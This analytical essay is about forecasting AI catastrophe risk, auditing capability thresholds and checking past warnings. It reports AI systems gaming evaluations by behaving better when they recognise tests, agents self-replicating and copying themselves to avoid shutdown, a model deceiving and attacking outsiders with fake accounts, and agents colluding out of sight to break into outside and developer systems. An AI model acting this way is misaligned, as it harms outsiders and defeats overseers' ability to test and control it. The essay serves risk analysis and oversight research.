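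The comparison with sales is weaker than it seems, because a business gets its conditional figures by counting how many of the customers who reach a stage complete it. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, so forecasters have to imagine each condition being met. But Kaufman is right that publishing the steps lets other people inspect them. Critics of the 2043 forecast could find the derailment problem and argue about robots because the forecast included ten separate numbers. If it had given only the final 0.4%, they would have had no individual estimates to correct. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to check a chain of estimates, but not to replace it with a single guess.

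### Obstacles counted twice

An analyst can find double counting by listing the obstacles each number allows for. If an obstacle is listed for two numbers, the analyst should decide which number it belongs to and re-estimate the other without it.

In the running example, the requirement already accounts for AI doing worse at real work than on tests. That is why 40 hours of real work became an 80% horizon of 200 hours on METR's tests, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of 800 hours. The trend must therefore also start from a horizon measured on tests. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in late November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 800 hours after 4.3 doublings, in March 2028. An analyst who also divided the starting horizon by five to adjust for real work would count the same gap twice and get a date eight months later.

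Detection can enter a forecast in three places: the skill the AI needs, its chance of success, and the chance that a catastrophe follows. It can be counted in more than one place if the events are different, such as an alarm during the theft and a police investigation six months later. But success in the running example already means that copies survive for three months and nobody can shut them all down. If a panelist lowers the chance of catastrophe because defenders might find the copies in the first week, the forecast counts the risk of discovery in that week twice.

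Research speed-up causes the opposite error, a date that is too early. The AI Futures Project estimated in November that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Dividing the time remaining in the running example by 1.7 would move the date from March 2028 to about September 2027. But horizons were growing quickly in 2026 partly because AI was already helping, so the measured trend includes some of that speed-up. The correct multiplier is

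speed-up expected during the forecast / average speed-up while the trend was measured

If those are 1.7 and 1.3, the multiplier is about 1.3 and the date is November 2027.

### Steps left out

Missing steps are harder to find because there is no number to inspect. The table lists common ones and what gives them away.

| Missing from the forecast | Symptom | Repair | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
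| Other routes to the same end | Every test uses one method | Add each route as a branch | Higher risk |
| Partial automation | Research speeds up only once AI can do all of it | Let the speed-up grow gradually | Earlier date |
| AI-assisted defence | Attackers improve while defenders stay the same | Forecast both | Lower risk |
| Human accomplices | The AI does every physical and legal task itself | Ask which tasks it could pay or persuade someone to do | Higher risk |
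| Affordances that replace skill | The requirement stays fixed as companies give AI more access | Set a requirement for each level of access | Earlier date |
| Unreleased models | The trend uses public release dates | Subtract the usual gap between internal use and release | Earlier date |
| Physical or institutional delay | Catastrophe follows the capability at once | Add time to build, travel, persuade or get approval | Later catastrophe |

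Accomplices don't have to know what they are doing. Soares points out that an AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people it never meets to do physical work, such as making RNA in a laboratory. An analyst who checks each row separately can also miss a dangerous combination. Murray and colleagues warn that a capability that raises no concern alone may do so when combined with another capability or affordance.

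Correcting an omission doesn't always change the date. If a company lets an agent manage its backups, stealing the weights may take far less skill. But in the running example, keeping a single copy going for three months also takes the skill of a criminal hacking group, so an easier theft raises the chance of success without lowering the overall requirement.

People have more time to respond if an AI needs factories or laboratories, but legislatures and courts may still take longer to respond than the AI takes to act.

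Looking for omissions can lead an analyst to overcorrect. In the first version of Kaufman's estimate, several categories of "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later decided was too high. Small probabilities for extra routes to catastrophe also add up. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one works. An analyst who adds a branch for "some other way" in several places should check how much those branches contribute together.

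### Models that recognize tests

Even a complete chain gives a bad answer if its measurements come from models that behave differently during tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

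A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

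In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If that result holds more widely, a model that recognizes a test could appear about five times less inclined to misbehave than it is.

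OpenAI found a bias in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a safety test may therefore fail it for reasons that don't apply in real use.

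Bad behavior shouldn't be discarded even when a model thought the situation was fake, since the model can be wrong about that and do real harm. In the institute's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was replayed in simulations, the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment.

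A symptom of test awareness is a difference in behavior between matched situations, either a test and real use or the same test with and without a line about testing. Once testers have measured the difference, the analyst can correct for it. Until then, the range for inclination should be wider in both directions. Test awareness can also distort trends. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. If their misbehavior in tests fell over the same months, the drop might reflect test awareness rather than better training.

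### The running example after the audit

In the running example, the forecast for the end of 2031 is 6.2% if nobody improves the safeguards and 1.5% if better ones arrive in 2030. The audit uses the 6.2% figure because the better safeguards might already include AI-assisted defence.

The forecast avoids two of the possible double counts because its trend starts from a test horizon and it has no separate multiplier for research speed-up. Partial automation makes little difference, since the yearly risk at the 50-hour level is only 0.01%. Six other corrections matter more, and each row of the table applies one of them alone. All the changes are stipulated.

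| Correction | Assumed change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.2% |
| Shared cause | Half of developers are careless, which makes an attempt and a resulting catastrophe each 1.5 times as likely; careful ones halve both | 7.4% |
| Containment counted twice | The chance that catastrophe follows rises by a quarter | 7.6% |
| Published models left out | They reach each level a year later and add the same yearly risk | 9.1% |
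| Unreleased models left out | From 2028 on, a sixth of each year's chance of arrival moves to the year before | 6.6% |
| AI-assisted defence left out | Success falls from 64% to 40% at 200 hours, and from 90% to 60% at 2,000 | 4.1% |
| Delay before harm left out | Catastrophe comes a year later | 3.4% |

The delay lowers the forecast for 2031 but not the eventual risk. The example was originally conditional on no rival AI defending, and adding AI-assisted defence drops that condition. Also dropping the condition that no one knowingly helps the AI would matter less. If accomplices raised the chance of success to 72% at 200 hours and 95% at 2,000 hours, the original forecast would rise only to 6.5%.

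Test awareness has no row because nobody knows which way to correct for it. The example assumes a 40% chance that an AI tries to replicate in a given year. If the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the original forecast could range from 3.2% to 11.8%. That is wider than the range of forecasts from applying the six corrections one at a time.

Applying only the four corrections that raise the forecast gives 13%, and applying only the two that lower it gives 2.3%. Applying all six gives 5%, close to the original forecast. An analyst who suspects that a forecast is too low or too high will find real faults that confirm the suspicion, so it is safer to list the faults in both directions before calculating the effect of any.

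## Checking old requirements against what happened

Since at least 2019, people have warned that particular AI capabilities are dangerous. AI has since acquired several of them, and no catastrophe has followed. Almost none of these people claimed that the capabilities were enough for a catastrophe, so its absence isn't strong evidence against the methods for setting capability requirements.

### What the warnings claimed

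In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. These uses are harmful but not catastrophic. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It released the model in stages and published the full version nine months later.

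In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tried to define when an AI could survive on its own. They described "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install copies on new machines and change strategy when one fails. They tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to phishing a student who had agreed to take part. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers chose tasks easier than real replication, so passing them was necessary but not sufficient for an agent to replicate. They claimed only that replication could have wide-reaching consequences.

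Anthropic set a threshold based on the same idea in September 2023. A model met it by passing half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and passing a task meant succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model could therefore meet the threshold with an overall success rate of 5%, by succeeding once at half of the tasks and never at the others. Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning and wrote that such a model would probably be unable to persist in the real world or get past even simple security.

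In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told agents to replicate themselves on the local device. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in five of ten trials, and one running Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in nine of ten. The paper calls replication an "essential step" for AI to outsmart people, which means it is necessary but not sufficient. The paper also predicts that people would eventually lose control of AI if the risk stayed unknown, but it gives no date, and the prediction no longer applies once people know about the risk.

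OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has the clearest thresholds for persuasion. A model reached "High" if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and "Critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI thought a High model could dramatically affect elections and a Critical one would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. A model that only matched a skilled human persuader in conversation would fall between "Medium" (as persuasive as typical human-written content) and High. OpenAI didn't claim that any of these levels was enough for a catastrophe.

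The same document does make one sufficiency claim, about hacking. OpenAI wrote that finding and executing exploits for all software "would lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". In April 2025 it weakened the claim by changing "would" to "could". It also lowered part of the threshold, from exploits across all software projects to exploits in many hardened critical systems, but left the explanation about all software in place.

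A year later Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and warned that the fallout "could be severe". When it gave more organizations access, it added that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate covers the severity of a successful attack but not the probability of one.

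| Capability | What its source claimed | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's writing (2019) | Harm is possible | Yes |
| Half of Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour tasks (2023) | Early warning | Almost certainly |
| "High" persuasion (2023) | Serious harm is possible | Depends on whether reach counts as well as skill |
| Exploits for all software (2023) | Enough for catastrophe | Not for all software |
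| Replication on a local machine (2024) | Necessary step | Yes |
| Mythos Preview's hacking (2026) | Severe harm is possible | Yes |

The one sufficiency claim has therefore hardly been tested. The nearest capability OpenAI has reported is in its Astra model, which could attack a wide range of well-defended targets by September 2026. That is close to the 2025 threshold, but three months is too short a time to draw conclusions.

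### Why no catastrophe followed

Some models have replicated themselves, but in tests that removed much of the difficulty. The agents in the 2024 replication experiment started in a folder containing their own program and weights, so they didn't have to steal anything, find a machine or hide. One failed when it shut itself down by killing the process running its own model. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These agents had to log in to the target machine and install missing software, but the definition of success still assumed that they had access to the machine.

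Other capabilities were real, but a further step was missing. A copy that has to pay for its own server needs to keep earning money, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that AI still struggles to run a business. His examples include a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. On RepliBench, models did worse at keeping their access than at getting money. For persuasion, the missing step may be getting an audience. A national campaigner has followers, an organization and a reputation, which even an AI that wins every argument lacks unless people supply them.

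Some evidence suggests that AI systems weren't inclined to cause harm, but little of it comes from the replication experiments. The agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to, and none refused. To demonstrate shutdown avoidance in 2024, the researchers added code that ordered the agent to replicate when someone tried to turn it off. In the 2025 follow-up, some agents working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut them down and copied themselves without explicit instructions, but the scenario was designed to test for this. As of its spring 2026 report, METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

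*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) questions the usual assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so because better capabilities help with almost any goal. An AI might hold back if it couldn't be sure that its successor would share its goals. But this offers limited protection while AI companies ask their models to help build the next ones, because a model that wouldn't start the process on its own may still do the work if assigned it.

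Safeguards explain little of the apparent lack of misuse after GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a 2019 newsletter article, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model before the company released it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

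Restricted access is a better explanation for Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws. But the model may also have been less dangerous in practice than its discoveries suggested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. According to *That Mythos moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, it completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, on small, weakly defended networks with no human defenders. Both explanations predict a quiet few months, so we can't tell from the quiet which is right. In October 2026, Anthropic opened its advanced hacking capabilities to more security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks, which makes the two explanations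 easier to compare.

The harm may also come later. In 2019 OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so the low level of GPT-2 misuse was weak evidence about how its successors would be used. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was partly about other developers' future models, and only eight months have passed since then.

Finally, a claim may simply be wrong. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the policy think tank CEPA, argues that the leading signals intelligence agencies have probably had similar hacking abilities for years. If so, the ability alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a good objection to any claim that doesn't account for who has the ability. It is weaker against OpenAI's 2023 claim, which was about unilateral actors, because an intelligence agency answers to governments and laws and has its own country's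 computers to protect. A criminal group or a misaligned AI may not be restrained by any of these.

### What a quiet record is worth

An analyst can calculate how much a quiet period should lower confidence in a sufficiency claim. Let p be the probability that the capability is enough for disaster, and d the chance that disaster would happen during the period if it is. If the capability isn't enough, no disaster happens. After a quiet period, the probability that the capability is enough becomes

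p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 20% and there would be an even chance of disaster within two years. After two quiet years, the probability is

0.2 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%

If the chance of disaster were only 10%, the probability would fall to 18%. The table continues both calculations.

| Quiet years | Even chance of disaster every two years | 10% chance every two years |
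|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 18% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 13% |

Two years have passed since the December 2024 replication paper. Someone might have given a 20% probability then that local replication was enough for disaster, and an even chance that, if it was, disaster would have happened by now. Since it hasn't, they should have lowered the 20% to about 11%. The missing steps are a reason to lower it further.

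The value of d has to reflect what people did during the period. If there was only a 50% chance that anyone would be in a position to misuse the capability, a 50% chance of disaster falls to 25%, and two years without a disaster lower the probability from 20% to 16%. If the harm couldn't have happened within two years, d is zero and the lack of a disaster is not evidence.

In the running example, the yearly risk at the 200-hour level with 2026 safeguards is 0.64%. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that this figure is right and an 80% chance that the true risk is zero. Two years without a catastrophe would lower the 20% only to 19.8%. Waiting for a catastrophe is therefore an almost impossible way to test a low yearly risk, and anyone can defend a failed warning by deciding afterwards that the risk had been low all along.

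### The incidents of July 2026

The record does include two incidents from July 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers.

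The incident shows that three parts of the rogue replication scenario are possible outside a staged demonstration: many agents can work together without permission, break into another company's systems, and use their developer's machines in ways the developer hasn't allowed. It doesn't show that agents can complete the remaining steps.

In the other incident, a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The test shows that a model will deceive and attack outsiders to complete a task, and can use false identities to do so. It is weaker evidence of whether safeguards would have stopped the model, because the testers had given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards.

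Both incidents weaken the explanation that AI isn't inclined to act. An ordinary assignment, without any desire for power, was enough to lead agents into attacks that nobody had asked for. The Hugging Face break-in also weakens the explanation that safeguards held, because the agents' isolation failed. Analysts who gave an attempt a low probability because agents hadn't yet made one should raise that probability.

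The incidents can also change the probability that a capability is enough for disaster. Suppose a serious break-in is twice as likely when the agents' capability is enough as when it isn't. After the two quiet years in the first calculation, the odds that the capability is enough are 1 to 8, or about 11%. The break-in doubles the odds to 1 to 4, which brings the probability back to 20% and cancels the effect of the two quiet years. But people discovered the break-in and no catastrophe followed, which is partly evidence that defenders can contain such attacks. If that makes the incident only 1.2 times as likely when the capability is enough, the probability rises from 11% to 13%.

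### Why thresholds move

Companies and evaluators have changed their thresholds repeatedly since 2023. Some suspect they do this to keep people alarmed after earlier warnings come to nothing. CEPA attributes some of the concern about Mythos to a public relations campaign meant to support regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that some people saw the restricted release as posturing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others saw a real change in capability.

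Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI can build exploits, and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The podcast host Rob Wiblin was evenly split on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, but he points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that no good benchmark measures what worried people most, its ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software. He adds that society's response should depend on what the model can do, not on how far ahead of other models it is.

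Raising a requirement after a period without disaster is also partly justified by probability. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% probability that level A is enough, 30% that it takes the higher level B, and 50% that neither is enough. The analyst also thinks that if A is enough, reaching it brings a 50% chance of disaster within two years. AI reaches A, and two years pass without disaster. The probabilities become 11%, 33% and 56%. B is now more likely to be the true requirement, but the combined probability that danger begins at A or B has fallen from 50% to 44%. An analyst who raises the requirement to B but still sees a 50% chance that danger begins by that level has ignored the evidence.

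Companies might instead be moving thresholds so that they can release their models. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI couldn't continue developing a model that was still at the Critical level after safeguards, and Critical models included any that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of subjects for further research. Its listed response is now to make replication a tracked category, so a model with that ability would lead OpenAI to add a rule instead of stopping development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework altogether, so a model's persuasiveness could no longer block its release under it.

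OpenAI explained that it now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that its account of how replication would cause harm wasn't mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to both changes and argued that defending only against dangers someone can describe in detail will fail. His objection is strongest against the requirement that a risk be measurable, because a capability that is hard to measure may still be dangerous. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accusing the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

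Competition can move a threshold too. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own would add, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic also replaced its own thresholds. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced two new ones, including one for AI that can do complex AI research independently. Anthropic's current policy presents capability thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry.

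Outsiders can't tell from the changes alone whether a company is learning or looking for an excuse. A company should replace a badly designed test, but it might also replace a test to get past an inconvenient result. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered an evaluation and Anthropic concluded that the test was overly conservative, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. The timing of a change is some evidence, since a threshold changed just after a model crosses it deserves more suspicion than one changed a year earlier.

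### Recording a requirement so that it can fail

Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by writing down, before a model reaches the required level, which results would prove the requirement wrong. They should specify whether the capability is meant to be necessary, sufficient or only a warning sign, because the same result can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. They should also record conditions, a probability and a date, and include results that would show the requirement was too high as well as results that would show it was too low.

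This is how an analyst might record the first step of the running example. All the entries are stipulated.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Capability | 80% horizon of 200 hours on a named version of METR's tests, counting cheating as failure |
| Claim | Sufficient to copy secret weights out, but not for the later steps |
| Conditions | Ordinary security, no human helpers, no rival AI defending |
| Prediction | The AI succeeds before detection 80% of the time |
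| Requirement too low if | A model at 200 hours succeeds in 11 or fewer of 20 trials |
| Requirement too high if | A model below 100 hours succeeds in 16 or more of 20 trials |
| Deadline | Three months after a model reaches 200 hours, with yearly trials of weaker models until then |
| Judge | An evaluator whom the developer can't overrule |

Testers would run the trials in sealed copies of 20 different company networks, with people responding to alarms. If the model's true success rate is 80%, it will succeed in 11 or fewer trials only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would be strong evidence against the requirement. If the true rate is 50%, the model will succeed in at least 16 trials less than 1% of the time.

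The later steps are harder to test. For these, the analyst can estimate the chances of smaller events, such as the chance that agents break into another company by the end of 2027, and the chance that they leave a working copy of themselves there if they do. Such events are likely enough for a few years of results to be informative.

The judge should apply the recorded rule even if the developer disagrees. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, but its internal safety group can conclude from the evidence as a whole that the model hasn't. Such judgment is useful when a test is faulty, but the group should keep the original result and explain its judgment beside it.

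Analysts will still need to revise their requirements, but they should add each revision as a new entry, with a date and a reason, and keep scoring the old one. OpenAI's 2023 claim that exploits for all software would lead to catastrophe would then stay on the record, and the 2025 wording, which says "could", would count as a separate, weaker claim.
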